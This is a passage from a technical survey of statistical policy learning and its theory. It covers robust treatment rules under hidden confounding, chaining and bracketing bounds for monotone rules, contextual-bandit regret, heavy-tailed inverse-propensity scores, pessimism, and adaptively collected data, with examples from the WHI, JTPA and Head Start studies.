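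The differences are small compared with the likely noise, and Kallus and Zhou report no standard errors. Blood pressure typically varies between people with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so even a simple comparison of two arms of 6,800 women has a standard error of about 0.3. Their estimator is probably noisier because it divides by the planned treatment probability of one half, although 50.2 per cent of the women received hormones. If blood pressure enters as a raw reading of around 125, this imbalance alone adds 1.0 to the estimated regret of treating everyone. The pattern across rows also suggests noise or unstable optimisation. A larger bonus makes treatment better for every woman, yet the policies for a bonus of 1.21 did worse than those for 0.93 at most of the middle values of Γ.

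To choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou removed one recorded characteristic at a time from the propensity model and checked how much the odds of treatment changed. Most of the odds ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, with age among the exceptions. If a hidden confounder is no stronger than a typical recorded characteristic, a Γ of about 1.25 is large enough. They also plotted how each learned policy would perform if the true confounding were stronger or weaker than assumed. The policy for Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true Γ was 1.1 to 1.2, while the policy for Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2.

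### A sharper worst case

Kallus and Zhou claim their worst case is sharp, meaning that some population consistent with the data and with Γ comes arbitrarily close to it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, call this worst case loose and say it leads to overly cautious policies.

The difference arises because the true weights average to one separately for people with each set of characteristics x, whereas Kallus and Zhou impose this only on the population as a whole. Suppose treated patients under 60 always have a loss of 0, treated patients over 60 always have a loss of 10, and the two groups are equally large. Because outcomes do not vary within a group, hidden confounding cannot change the average loss under treatment, which is exactly 5. With Γ = 1.5 and nominal propensities of one half, the population-wide constraint still allows each older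 patient to count 1.5 times as much as a younger one, which gives a worst case of 6.

The sharp worst case again uses only the limits a and b, but the cut-off depends on x. For an upper bound on the average outcome, the highest share 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes among people with the same characteristics and action get weight b, and the rest get weight a. With Γ = 1.5, the top 40 per cent get weight b.

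This cut-off does not depend on the policy. Each x has a single lower bound on the treatment effect, τ⁻(x), equal to the lower bound on the treated average minus the upper bound on the untreated average. If higher outcomes are better, the worst-case improvement over treating no one is E[τ⁻(X)π(X)]. Maximizing this is an ordinary policy-learning problem with τ⁻ in place of the treatment effect, so the regret bound needs covering numbers only for the policies and no longer requires the monotone functions or the convex-hull theorem.

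Jin and colleagues construct doubly robust scores for this objective, which require estimates of the propensities, the cut-offs and the average outcomes beyond them. Regret here is the shortfall from the best worst-case value in the policy class. If the estimation errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), regret is of order √(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d. The constant is a universal number times the root-mean-square score, so stronger confounding affects the bound through the size of the scores.

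They also study a second objective, the worst-case average outcome itself. To maximize it, a planner with no restrictions on the policy treats people if the lower bound on their average outcome with treatment exceeds the lower bound without it. The improvement objective is stricter, since the lower bound with treatment must exceed the upper bound without it. Under unconfoundedness, the two objectives lead to the same policy.

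In a simulation with 2,000 cases and a true Γ of 4.5, the method of Athey and Wager, which assumes unconfoundedness, treated 95 per cent of people. As the assumed Γ rose, the share treated fell steeply under Kallus and Zhou's method and more gradually under the sharp improvement objective. The improvement objective gave higher average outcomes than the worst-case average objective when the assumed Γ was below its true value, and lower ones when it was above.

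Jin and colleagues then return to the JTPA data, now with actual participation in the programme as the treatment. The lottery decided only who was eligible, and about 23 per cent of the 9,223 applicants did not comply with their assignment, perhaps because of motivation or childcare duties. To choose Γ, they use the lottery to bound the effect of participation without assuming unconfoundedness, then pick the smallest Γ whose lower bounds are at least as pessimistic as the lottery-based ones for 80 per cent of applicants. This gives 2.5 for the improvement objective and 4.5 for the worst-case average, both much larger than the values that seemed plausible in the WHI data.

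Once a cost of $1,216 per participant is subtracted, the policy that ignores confounding trains nearly everyone. As the assumed confounding grows, the robust policies concentrate on people with more education and lower previous earnings. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, by contrast, the method that assumes unconfoundedness enrols no children, while the robust one gives priority to children from poorer families whose mothers have less education.

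## Policy classes too rich for the entropy integral

The data led the robust Head Start policy to give priority to poorer children. Elsewhere the law fixes such priorities in advance, for instance by requiring that no one lose a place by becoming poorer or sicker. With one covariate, only threshold rules satisfy this requirement. With several covariates, so many rules satisfy it that Dudley's integral diverges, and with three or more the guaranteed regret shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

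### Monotone rules and their brackets

Suppose each covariate is coded so that a larger number means greater need. A rule is monotone if, whenever it treats someone, it also treats everyone whose need is at least as great in every covariate. With two covariates, the treated region is everything above and to the right of a downward-sloping boundary.

Monotonicity does not restrict how a rule treats two applicants if one is poorer and the other sicker. If a sample lies along a line on which each person is poorer but healthier than the one before, a monotone rule can treat any subset of them. The VC dimension is therefore infinite for two or more covariates, and the lower bound for unrestricted rules applies: no method has regret that shrinks to zero uniformly over all populations. Kitagawa and colleagues exclude populations concentrated along such a line by assuming that the covariates have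 a joint density below a fixed limit.

Under this assumption we can count monotone rules approximately. Suppose d covariates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and we cut each one's range into m equal parts, giving m^d cells. For any monotone rule, the lower rule treats only the cells that the monotone rule treats entirely, and the upper rule also treats the cells that the monotone rule treats in part. These two rules form a bracket, which contains every rule that lies between them.

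The size of a bracket is the share of the population on which its lower and upper rules disagree. Along a diagonal line of cells, need rises in all covariates at once, so if the rule treats anyone in one cell, it must treat everyone in the next. Each line therefore contains at most one partly treated cell. There are at most d·m^(d−1) such lines, so the bracket has size at most d/m.

With two covariates, there are C(2m, m) monotone rules made of whole cells, which is 184,756 for m = 10 and always below 4^m. For d covariates, the logarithm of the number of such rules is of order m^(d−1). The bracketing entropy at size ε, the logarithm of the number of brackets of that size needed to enclose the class, is therefore at most a constant times ε^(−r) with r = d − 1. Kitagawa and colleagues take this bound from Dudley and allow any bounded density.

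### Where Dudley's integral stops converging

Because the L2 distance between two yes-or-no rules is the square root of the share δ on which they disagree, an entropy of δ^(−r) in terms of the share is an entropy of ε^(−p) in terms of the distance, with p = 2r. Dudley's integral behaves in three different ways:

- For p < 2, the integral of ε^(−p/2) from 0 to 1 is 2/(2 − p), and the error shrinks like 1/√n.
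- For p = 2, the integral from α to 1 is log(1/α), which grows without limit as α falls. Stopping the chain at α = 3/√n gives an error of order (log n)/√n.
- For p > 2, the integral grows like a power of 1/α. Stopping the chain where the entropy equals n/9, at α = (9/n)^(1/p), gives a truncated bound of at most 4p/(p − 2) · (9/n)^(1/p).

*Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) proves regret bounds with the same threshold at p = 2, using brackets instead of covers. The bounds also hold when the data-collection process changes its propensities as it learns.

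With four covariates, monotone rules have r = 3 and p = 6, so the truncated bound on the Rademacher complexity shrinks like n^(−1/6). If the entropy were exactly ε^(−6), reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about 420 billion cases.

### A better last step for yes-or-no rules

The truncated bound is too loose for yes-or-no rules because it uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality at the end of the chain. Suppose a rule disagrees with its last approximation on a share δ of the sample. Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the signed average of the difference by √δ. But only δn of the n terms are non-zero, and each of those has size 1, so the signed average is at most δ.

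This changes where the chain should stop. A link between rules that disagree on a share δ of cases has a standard deviation of √(δ/n), and there are about exp(δ^(−r)) such links, so the largest is of order δ^((1−r)/2)/√n. For r > 1, the finest links contribute the most. If the remainder is δ, it balances their contribution at δ = n^(−1/(r+1)), and the error is the same size. If the remainder is √δ, the balance is at δ = n^(−1/r), and the error is n^(−1/(2r)). Ignoring constants, with 10,000 cases and r = 3, the error is 0.10 for a remainder of δ and 0.22 for a remainder of √δ.

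The argument still needs brackets because the density assumption controls disagreement in the population, while the last step of the chain concerns disagreement in the sample. Two monotone rules can agree on 99 per cent of the population but disagree on a larger share of the sample, because one of them can wind around the sampled applicants near the boundary. A bracket prevents this. Any rule between the bracket's lower and upper rules differs from the lower one only where those two disagree. That region is fixed before sampling, so its share of the sample is close to its share of the population. Because the chain now relies on population variances, Bernstein's inequality replaces Massart's lemma.

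In *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions*, Han (2019) makes this argument for any class of sets with r ≠ 1. He also proves that the uniform deviation really is of order n^(−1/(r+1)) for r > 1 if the entropy of the class has a matching lower bound. Kitagawa and colleagues derive the same rate for regret.

| Covariates | r | Truncated bound | Data needed to halve it | Bound with brackets | Data needed to halve it |
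|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (log n)/√n | 5.6 times, starting from 10,000 cases | (log n)/√n | 5.6 times, starting from 10,000 cases |
| 3 | 2 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 5 | 4 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |

With four covariates, cutting the error to a tenth takes a million times as much data under the truncated bound and 10,000 times as much with brackets.

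The improvement depends on the rules being yes-or-no. If two lotteries differ by 0.1 in the probability they give to every applicant, their L2 distance and their average difference are both 0.1, so nothing is gained. In 1993 Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart constructed a class of rough functions for which, as Han recounts, the best-fitting function converges at the slow rate the truncated integral predicts.

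### Why four covariates cost so much data

No method can have a faster worst-case rate than n^(−1/4) for monotone rules on four covariates. Cutting each covariate into tenths, numbered 1 to 10, gives 10,000 cells. In 670 of them the four numbers add up to 22, and no two of these cells are comparable, because a cell with a higher number in one covariate has a lower number in another. Suppose treatment helps everyone in cells with a higher sum and harms everyone in cells with a lower sum, and a separate coin toss decides whether it helps or harms everyone in each of the 670 cells. However the coins land, some monotone rule makes the right choice for everyone in the population.

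A sample of 10,000 people leaves about 37 per cent of the 670 cells empty. Even if one case were enough to determine the right decision for its cell, any method would have to guess in the 246 empty cells and would get half of them wrong, which is 1.2 per cent of the population. With 160,000 cases and each covariate cut into twentieths, 5,340 cells have the middle sum, and the same calculation gives 0.6 per cent, so sixteen times the data halves the loss.

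Nobody in this population has an effect near zero, so the population satisfies the margin condition in its strongest form. A margin therefore does not speed up the worst-case rate for r > 1. Han's result for classification is consistent with this. If the class contains the best possible rule and the excess error is at least proportional to the share of wrong decisions, the excess error shrinks like n^(−1/(r+1)), which is faster than 1/√n only for r < 1.

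### Smoother boundaries

The rate improves if the boundary of the treated region has to be smooth. Suppose each rule treats a person if the last covariate exceeds some function g of the others. If two such functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their rules disagree on a share of the population of at most order ε. The entropy of the rules is therefore no larger than that of the functions. For functions of d − 1 covariates with smoothness s (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), the entropy is of order ε^(−(d−1)/s).

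| Restriction on the treated region, four covariates | r | Regret bound | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, or a boundary of bounded slope | 3 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Convex, or a boundary with two bounded derivatives | 3/2 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| Boundary with four bounded derivatives | 3/4 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Linear | finite VC dimension | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

Monotone rules are in the same row as boundaries of bounded slope because a monotone boundary has bounded slope when its height is measured along the diagonal on which all needs rise together. An office with four covariates and a few thousand cases would therefore have to justify a much stronger restriction than monotonicity to get the usual rate.

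### A monotone rule for the JTPA applicants

Kitagawa and colleagues fit a monotone rule to the 9,223 JTPA applicants, giving priority to people with less education and lower prior earnings. They learn the rule on 6,917 applicants and evaluate it on the other 2,306, which avoids optimistic bias. With treatment costs included, the rule treats 78 per cent of people and gains $626 per person over treating no one (95 per cent interval −$618 to $1,869). Treating everyone gains $67 (−$1,425 to $1,559). The evaluation sample is too small to show that either policy is better than treating no one.

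The linear programme that finds the rule determines treatment only for the combinations of education and earnings in the sample. Every monotone way of extending the rule to other combinations has the same estimated value, and in the worst-case population described above, the regret comes from those combinations. Kitagawa and colleagues treat a new applicant only if the linear programme assigns treatment to some applicant in the training data with at least as much education and at least as high earnings.

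The (log n)/√n rate for two covariates assumes a continuous density. Years of education are discrete, which helps here. If education takes 12 values, a monotone rule sets one earnings threshold for each value. The class of these rules can shatter at most one applicant per value, because two applicants with the same education are always comparable. Its VC dimension d is therefore at most 12, and the bound of order √(d/n) for finite VC dimension applies to every population.

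### Which classes have a 1/√n limit for every population

The guarantee for monotone rules holds only because the density assumption excludes the populations where it would fail. A uniform Donsker class needs no such assumption, because the estimation errors of all its functions, multiplied by √n, converge jointly to a Gaussian process, uniformly over all populations. Dudley proved that a class of yes-or-no functions has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

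Rudelson and Vershynin (2004), in *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies*, come close to a complete answer for bounded real-valued functions, such as lotteries. A class shatters a set of points at scale t if each point has a level h such that, for every way of splitting the set in two, some function in the class is at most h on one part and at least h + t on the other. Let v(t) be the size of the largest set that the class shatters at scale t. They prove that

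∫ √v(t) dt < ∞ implies uniform Donsker, which implies v(t) ≤ C/t² for some constant C.

For yes-or-no rules, v(t) equals the VC dimension for every t up to 1, so the integral is the square root of the VC dimension. For non-decreasing functions of one covariate with values between 0 and 1, the levels of neighbouring points must be at least t apart, so v(t) is 1/t rounded down. The integral is then at most 2, even though v(t) grows without bound as t approaches 0. Monotone functions of two covariates include the monotone yes-or-no rules, which have infinite VC dimension, so v(t) is infinite and the condition fails.

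Only a narrow band of classes remains undecided. For example, if v(t) is exactly of order 1/t², the necessary condition holds, but √v(t) is of order 1/t, so its integral diverges logarithmically. Rudelson and Vershynin also prove that the integral of √v(t) equals the entropy integral up to a constant factor, where the entropy is the largest over all populations. So one can check whether Dudley's integral converges by looking for shattered sets, which is often easier than constructing covers.

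### Learning while deciding

In a contextual bandit, a learner sees one applicant at a time, chooses an action and observes only that action's outcome. Regret is now the total amount by which the learner's outcomes over t rounds fall short of those of the best policy in the class. Cumulative regret of order √t corresponds to an average of order 1/√t per round.

Bibaut, Chambaz and van der Laan (2020), in *Generalized Policy Elimination*, extend an algorithm for finite classes to infinite ones. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, at first the whole class, and repeats three steps:

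1. It picks a policy g from the list and mixes in a small probability of a random action. For every candidate f, the ratio f/g, summed over the K actions and averaged over past applicants, may not exceed 2K. A fair lottery would give a ratio of K for every candidate, so the learner loses at most a factor of about two in precision while using only policies that still look good.
2. It applies the mixture to the next applicant and updates the inverse-propensity estimates of all candidates.
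3. It deletes every policy whose estimated loss exceeds the lowest by more than a threshold, which comes from a uniform deviation bound.

If the entropy is of order ε^(−p) with p < 1, the entropy itself has a finite integral, not only its square root, and total regret is of order √t up to logarithms. This is the best possible rate, and Bibaut and colleagues were the first to prove it for classes of infinite VC dimension with an algorithm that solves a limited number of standard optimisation problems. For p > 1 their bound is t^(1−1/(2p)), again up to logarithms. They attribute the condition p < 1 to their proof technique and conjecture that optimal regret is possible for larger classes.

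For such classes they also analyse ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability δ and otherwise follows the policy with the best estimate so far. Exploration adds regret of δ per round. The estimates rest on about δt random actions, so following the chosen policy adds regret of about (δt)^(−1/2) per round for p < 2 and (δt)^(−1/p) for p > 2. Balancing the two terms gives total regret of order t^(2/3) for p < 2 and t^(p/(p+1)) for p > 2. Their final theorem gives the exponent p/(p+1) for every p, but for p < 2 this does not follow from the two terms and is probably a misprint.

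| p | Policy elimination | ε-greedy | Learner who sees the outcomes of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | t^0.50 | t^0.67 | t^0.50 |
| 1.25 | t^0.60 | t^0.67 | t^0.50 |
| 1.5 | t^0.67 | t^0.67 | t^0.50 |
| 4 | t^0.88 | t^0.80 | t^0.75 |

Policy elimination has the better bound up to p = 1.5, and ε-greedy does for larger p. The last row describes lotteries on four covariates whose probabilities change at a bounded rate. *Contextual bandits with surrogate losses* (Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2018) had already shown that regret of order t^(d/(d+1)) is achievable for such policies with d covariates, which is also t^0.80 when d = 4.

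The guarantee for policy elimination applies to fewer policies than the exponent p suggests. It uses the largest difference in two policies' probabilities for any applicant as the distance between them. Two different yes-or-no rules are always at distance 1, so no infinite class of them has a finite cover, and the theorem does not apply to monotone yes-or-no rules. It also excludes one of the paper's own examples, sums of one-variable functions with limited total variation, since these include step functions. The theorem does apply to smooth lotteries, for which p is the number of covariates divided by the smoothness. With four covariates, p < 1 requires more than four bounded derivatives. The analysis of ε-greedy uses average distances and has no such restriction.

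Bibaut and colleagues concede that policy elimination may not be practical. If it deletes the best policy by bad luck, it can never bring that policy back. Choosing the policy for round t can also take on the order of (Kt)² log t calls to each of two optimisation routines, where K is the number of actions. With two actions, that is about 28 million calls to each routine for the thousandth applicant.

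## Data in which some actions were rarely tried

Policy elimination chooses its own actions, so it can keep testing every promising policy. Most analysts must use a log that somebody else produced, which may contain few examples of the action that interests them. Suppose a clinic gave a new drug to a random 1 per cent of its patients, and half of all patients would recover if given it. The outcome is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Under the policy of giving everyone the drug, a patient who got the drug and recovered has an inverse-propensity score of 100, and every other patient has a score of 0.

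A score of 100 has probability 0.005, so the scores average 0.5, as they should. Their mean square is 50 and their standard deviation is about 7. A chaining bound built on the largest score uses 100 instead of 7, so it is about 14 times too wide, and making up for that takes 200 times as much data. Athey and Wager's bounds already use the root-mean-square score, but they assume overlap and large samples. When propensities are tiny or keep falling, the rare large scores must be handled separately.

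### Which Orlicz norm suits which tail

The sub-Gaussian norm describes these scores badly. For the drug policy it is 43, six times the standard deviation, because exp(Z²/C²) gives so much weight to the few scores of 100. The norm built on exp(x) − 1, which suits tails that fall like exp(−t), is 19. The tail of an average of many such scores falls like that of a normal variable for moderate deviations and like exp(−t) only for extreme ones. Sara van de Geer and Johannes Lederer defined the Bernstein-Orlicz norm for tails of this kind in 2013.

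| How the tail falls | Suitable measure of size | Largest of m variables grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²) | Norm from exp(x²) − 1 | √(log m) | Signed averages of scores on a fixed sample |
| exp(−t) | Norm from exp(x) − 1 | log m | Squares of normal variables |
| exp(−t²) at first, then exp(−t) | Bernstein-Orlicz norm | √(log m) at first, then log m | Averages of scores with rare large values |
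| t^(−a) | Moments of order below a | m^(1/a) | Scores whose propensities come arbitrarily close to zero |

Bernstein's inequality gives the mixed tail explicitly. If the scores have standard deviation s and lie within b of their mean, then

P(|V̂(π) − V(π)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt² / (2s² + 2bt/3)).

For the drug policy and 10,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the estimate's error by 1.36 at 95 per cent confidence, which is useless because a recovery rate lies between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality gives 0.20, and a normal approximation gives 0.14.

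For m policies, the expected largest error is at most

s√(2 log m / n) + b log m / (3n).

With 1,000 policies like this one, the bound is 0.28, compared with 1.86 for the bound that uses only the range. The first term is about √(log m / (ne)), where e is the propensity, so the accuracy depends on the 100 patients who got the drug and hardly on the other 9,900. The second term is smaller than the first when the expected number of patients who got the drug exceeds (log m)/9, which is less than 2 even for a million policies.

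In a chain, the second term does not shrink from link to link, because two policies that disagree about a single patient can still differ by 100 in that patient's score. The chain must therefore stop early, and the error left at the last step becomes important. In *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, Bibaut and colleagues bound this remainder with brackets for the policies themselves, before any weighting. A patient gets the drug with probability e and then has a weight of 1/e, so the weights average to one and drop out of the expected size of the bracket. If the lower and upper rules disagree about 0.1 per cent of patients, the remainder is 0.001. Brackets for the weighted scores would give only the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, √(0.001/0.01) = 0.32.

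### Scores with infinite variance

Bernstein's inequality still needs a finite variance, and bounded outcomes do not guarantee one. Suppose propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone recovers. A score then exceeds t with probability 1/(2t²), so its variance is infinite. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) assumes only that the scores have a finite moment of order 1 + ε for some ε between 0 and 1, which holds in this example for every ε below 1. The estimator replaces the average score by (1/λ) log of the average of exp(λ · score), with a negative λ that dampens large scores. This reduces the noise but biases the estimate downward. For the drug policy and λ = −0.01, it gives 0.32 in a sample whose plain average is 0.5.

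Clipping makes the same tradeoff by replacing every weight above a cap with the cap. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) identifies weak overlap as a primary source of large weights and high variance. A cap of 20 lowers the standard deviation of the drug policy's scores from 7 to 1.4, but it also lowers their mean from 0.5 to 0.1. If the drug is the best treatment, a learner that uses clipped scores will probably never identify it as the best.

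### Subtracting the uncertainty

Another remedy keeps the same scores but changes how the learner chooses. Suppose half of the patients got a standard treatment with a 60 per cent recovery rate, and each of 50 alternatives, all with a 50 per cent recovery rate, went to 1 per cent of patients. With 10,000 patients, the estimated recovery rate for each alternative has a standard error of 0.07. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will then pick one of the worse alternatives about 98 per cent of the time. If it first subtracts three standard errors from every estimate, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time.

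Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, turn this idea, known as pessimism, into a general method. Their learner picks the policy with the largest V̂(π) − u(π), where u(π) is a penalty that depends on the policy and the data. Suppose that every policy's estimate lies within u(π) of its value. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − u(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2u(π*).

The first and last steps use the assumption, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the largest penalised estimate. Regret is therefore at most 2u(π*), which depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy. With the usual learner, the bound is twice the largest uncertainty in the whole class.

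Pessimism does not help if the best treatment is rare. Suppose a single alternative, given to 1 per cent of patients, raises recovery from 55 to 60 per cent. With a penalty of two standard errors, the learner picks it about 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent without a penalty.

### The self-normalised bound

The penalty has to be valid for all policies at once without a limit on the scores. Self-normalisation achieves this by dividing each policy's error by an estimate of its own size. On a fixed sample, the signed sum Σ σᵢ f_π(Zᵢ) has variance Σ f_π(Zᵢ)². Dividing the sum by the square root of this variance gives a variable that exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/2), however large the scores are. If the class produces S labellings, a union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

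|Σ σᵢ f_π(Zᵢ)| ≤ √(2 log(2S/δ)) · √(Σ f_π(Zᵢ)²).

For a policy class with Natarajan dimension D and K actions, log S is at most D log(nK²). Chaining would remove the log n term, but it is hard to apply here because neighbouring policies have different divisors.

Undoing the symmetrisation brings in the imaginary second sample, whose squared scores nobody has observed. Jin and colleagues therefore use V_π, the largest of three quantities, where eᵢ is the propensity of the action that π chooses for case i:

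- the observed spread, (1/n) √(Σ 1/eᵢ²), summed over the cases whose recorded action agrees with π
- the expected spread, (1/n) √(Σ 1/eᵢ), summed over all cases
- the fluctuation of the observed spread around the expected one, (1/n) (Σ 1/eᵢ³)^(1/4), summed over all cases

For the drug policy, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.03. The theorem assumes outcomes between 0 and 1 and known propensities. It sets the penalty to βV_π, with

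β ≥ 10 √(2(D log(nK²) + log(16/δ))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate then lies within its penalty of the true value, and regret is at most 2βV_{π*}, where π* is the best policy.

For linear rules on two variables, two actions, 10,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, β is about 87. If the best policy's actions always have a propensity of one half, the regret bound is 2.45, and it falls below 1 only at about 70,000 cases. If they have a propensity of 0.01, the bound falls below 1 only at about 4.5 million cases. The constants are again much too large. For the drug policy, the bound on signed sums justifies a penalty of 0.6, while the theorem's penalty is 8.7. Jin and colleagues use values of β between 0.1 and 15 in their experiments and choose among them by cross-validation.

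The theorem matters mainly because it shows how regret depends on the propensities. If the best policy's actions have propensities of at least C, regret is of order √(D/(Cn)), up to logarithms, whatever the propensities of the other actions. No method can guarantee regret below 0.12 √(D/(Cn)) in the worst case. Worst-case regret therefore has to grow like 1/√C, a question that Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound left open. For a propensity of 0.01, this is a factor of 10, whereas their upper bound contains a factor of 100.

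The guarantee also covers cases in which the best policy has poor overlap but a slightly worse one has good overlap. Regret is then at most the gap in value between the two policies plus twice the second policy's penalty. The method requires known propensities, and Jin and colleagues leave estimated ones as an open problem because the log contains little information about the propensity of an action that rarely appears in it.

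### Logs that a learning algorithm produced

Tiny propensities are typical of adaptive experiments, in which an algorithm changes the propensities as outcomes arrive and rarely tries actions that seem poor. If the algorithm records its propensities, inverse-propensity scores remain unbiased given the earlier rounds. Their errors are therefore martingale differences, meaning that each has mean zero given the past, although its spread depends on the past.

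Ordinary symmetrisation fails for such data because it swaps cases between two samples, which is valid only if the cases do not influence one another. Suppose the first patient recovers on the drug, and the algorithm then raises the drug's propensity from 0.5 to 0.9. If we swap this patient for one who did not recover, the later propensities no longer fit the history, so the altered log has a different probability from the original.

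Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, use a sequential version that Alexander Rakhlin and others developed. For each round, they draw a counterpart to the real case from the same history. Swapping the two is harmless within that round, but the rest of the log can depend on which one stayed. After symmetrisation, the signed sum is therefore

Σ σₜ f_π(zₜ(σ₁, …, σₜ₋₁)).

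The cases zₜ label the nodes of a binary tree, and the earlier coin flips determine which node comes next. Each flip is still fair given the earlier ones, so the sum keeps its normal-like tail. The bound uses the worst possible tree.

Chaining on the tree requires covers in which the approximation to a policy may depend on the path. Zhan and colleagues set aside the unlikely event that the sum of squared scores is far larger than expected. On the remaining paths, they bound the covers' size by the Hamming covering numbers used for decision trees, so their result has the same entropy integral κ(Π). Counting labellings is simpler and worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor. New patients' characteristics do not depend on earlier treatments, so we can fix all the characteristics first, and each labelling then gives a single martingale.

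### How fast exploration may decay

Let gₜ be the smallest propensity that any action can have in round t. Every action is then tried at least Σgₜ times in expectation, and this sum serves as the sample size. If outcomes lie between −M and M and Σgₜ is at least 9D, Zhan and colleagues prove that every method has an expected regret of at least 0.006 M√(D/Σgₜ) on some population. Their method has regret of order κ(Π)/√Σgₜ, up to logarithms.

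The table assumes gₜ = 0.1·t^(−α).

| α | Guaranteed expected tries in 10,000 rounds | Regret shrinks like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 1/3 | 70 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1/2 | 20 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 0.8 | 3 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |

For α above 1, the expected number of tries stays finite forever, and no method can guarantee a near-optimal policy.

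The first version of Zhan and colleagues' upper bound was much weaker, at n^(−(1/2 − α)), which does not shrink for α = 1/2. It was weaker because they covered the weighted scores on every conceivable sample, which brings in the largest weight, n^α. Bibaut and colleagues used population variances, which bring in only n^(α/2), and reached the rate n^(−(1−α)/2). Zhan and colleagues then tightened their analysis to match. The constants are still too large for the bound to be useful in any experiment. For depth-2 trees on ten covariates, two actions and α = 1/2, the final bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 3 × 10¹⁷ rounds.

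Zhan and colleagues weight the score of round t in proportion to gₜ to reach the best rate for every sequence gₜ. If gₜ decays like t⁻ᵅ, equal weights give the same rate and increase the bound by a factor of 1/√(1 − α²), which is 1.15 for α = 1/2. Weighting matters more when exploration stops abruptly. Suppose every action has a propensity of at least 0.5 for 5,000 rounds and at least 0.001 for the next 5,000. The main term of the bound is then 11 times as large with equal weights as with the best weights, because the second half adds much noise and almost no information.

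Bibaut and colleagues also give rates for richer classes and easier populations, with n^(1−α) replacing n in the rates for independent data. If the bracketing entropy is of order ε^(−p) with p > 2, regret is of order n^(−(1−α)/p). If the class contains the best conceivable policy, effects cross zero at a steady slope, and p is close to zero, regret is close to n^(−2(1−α)/3).

These rates are for the worst case, in which the experiment rarely tried the best actions. A well-designed algorithm tries them often. Jin and colleagues prove that, with pessimism, regret is of order n^(−1/2) up to logarithms if the propensities of the best policy's actions stay above a fixed level, even if the other propensities vanish quickly. The constant in their β rises from about 14 to at least 67.

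Their simulations use logs from Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is currently believed to be best. With ten actions, a correct model of the outcomes and a floor that fell like n^(−1/2), the learner without a penalty got worse as the log grew, while the pessimistic learner did well. Both did badly on logs that favoured poor actions. Jin and colleagues also turned 33 public classification datasets into bandit problems. The pessimistic learner did better in many cases, most clearly when the floor fell quickly, but pessimism made little difference when the floor fell like n^(−0.2).

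### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies pessimism to goals other than the average outcome. A clinic, for example, may care most about the patients who do worst. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under each policy and compute the risk measure from it. For outcomes between 0 and B, an error of ε in the distribution function changes the average by at most εB, and the average of the worst-off tenth by at most 10εB. Regret is again of order 1/√n if the best policy has overlap. Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk measures add no statistical difficulty, which is true of the rate. But the bound for the worst-off tenth is still 10 times larger, so the same guarantee takes about 100 times as many cases as it does for the average.

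Wan and colleagues' method can also handle policies that choose actions nobody in the log could have received. It assigns the worst possible outcome to each patient for whom the policy chooses such an action, so the policy's estimated value falls only in proportion to the number of these patients. Jin and colleagues give such a policy an estimate of minus infinity, even if only one patient is affected.

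*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism while the experiment is running. In each round, its algorithm follows the policy with the best clipped estimate after a penalty for variance, and it sets no fixed minimum on the propensities. The proof uses a self-normalised chaining bound for martingales and assumes one strong condition. As a policy's regret falls, the variance of the weights needed to evaluate the best policy from data collected by the first policy must fall at least as fast as some power β of the regret.

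Their example has one type of patient and two treatments, and every policy gives the better treatment with a probability between c and 1 − c. A policy's regret is proportional to the distance between that probability and 1 − c, and the variance is roughly proportional to the square of that distance, so the condition holds with β = 1. For classes with finitely many parameters, total regret is then of order (log n)². After a million rounds that is about 190, compared with 1,000 for √n, ignoring constants. With β = 1/2, total regret is of order n^(1/3), up to logarithms. The theorem measures distances between the logarithms of the policies' probabilities, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no rules, which give some treatments probability 0, because log 0 is infinite.

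In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) construct a confidence interval for the gain of the best yes-or-no policy over a baseline. For each round, they learn a policy from the earlier rounds and evaluate it on the new case, so no policy is evaluated on a case it was learned from. The interval's width is of order n^(−(1−α)/2), the same as the worst-case regret of the learned policies. Regret that large would push the estimate down by about the width of the interval. They prove that for any fixed population and every α below 1, expected regret shrinks faster than this, without requiring a margin condition or a unique best policy. This extends the faster rate for fixed populations from independent to adaptive data.

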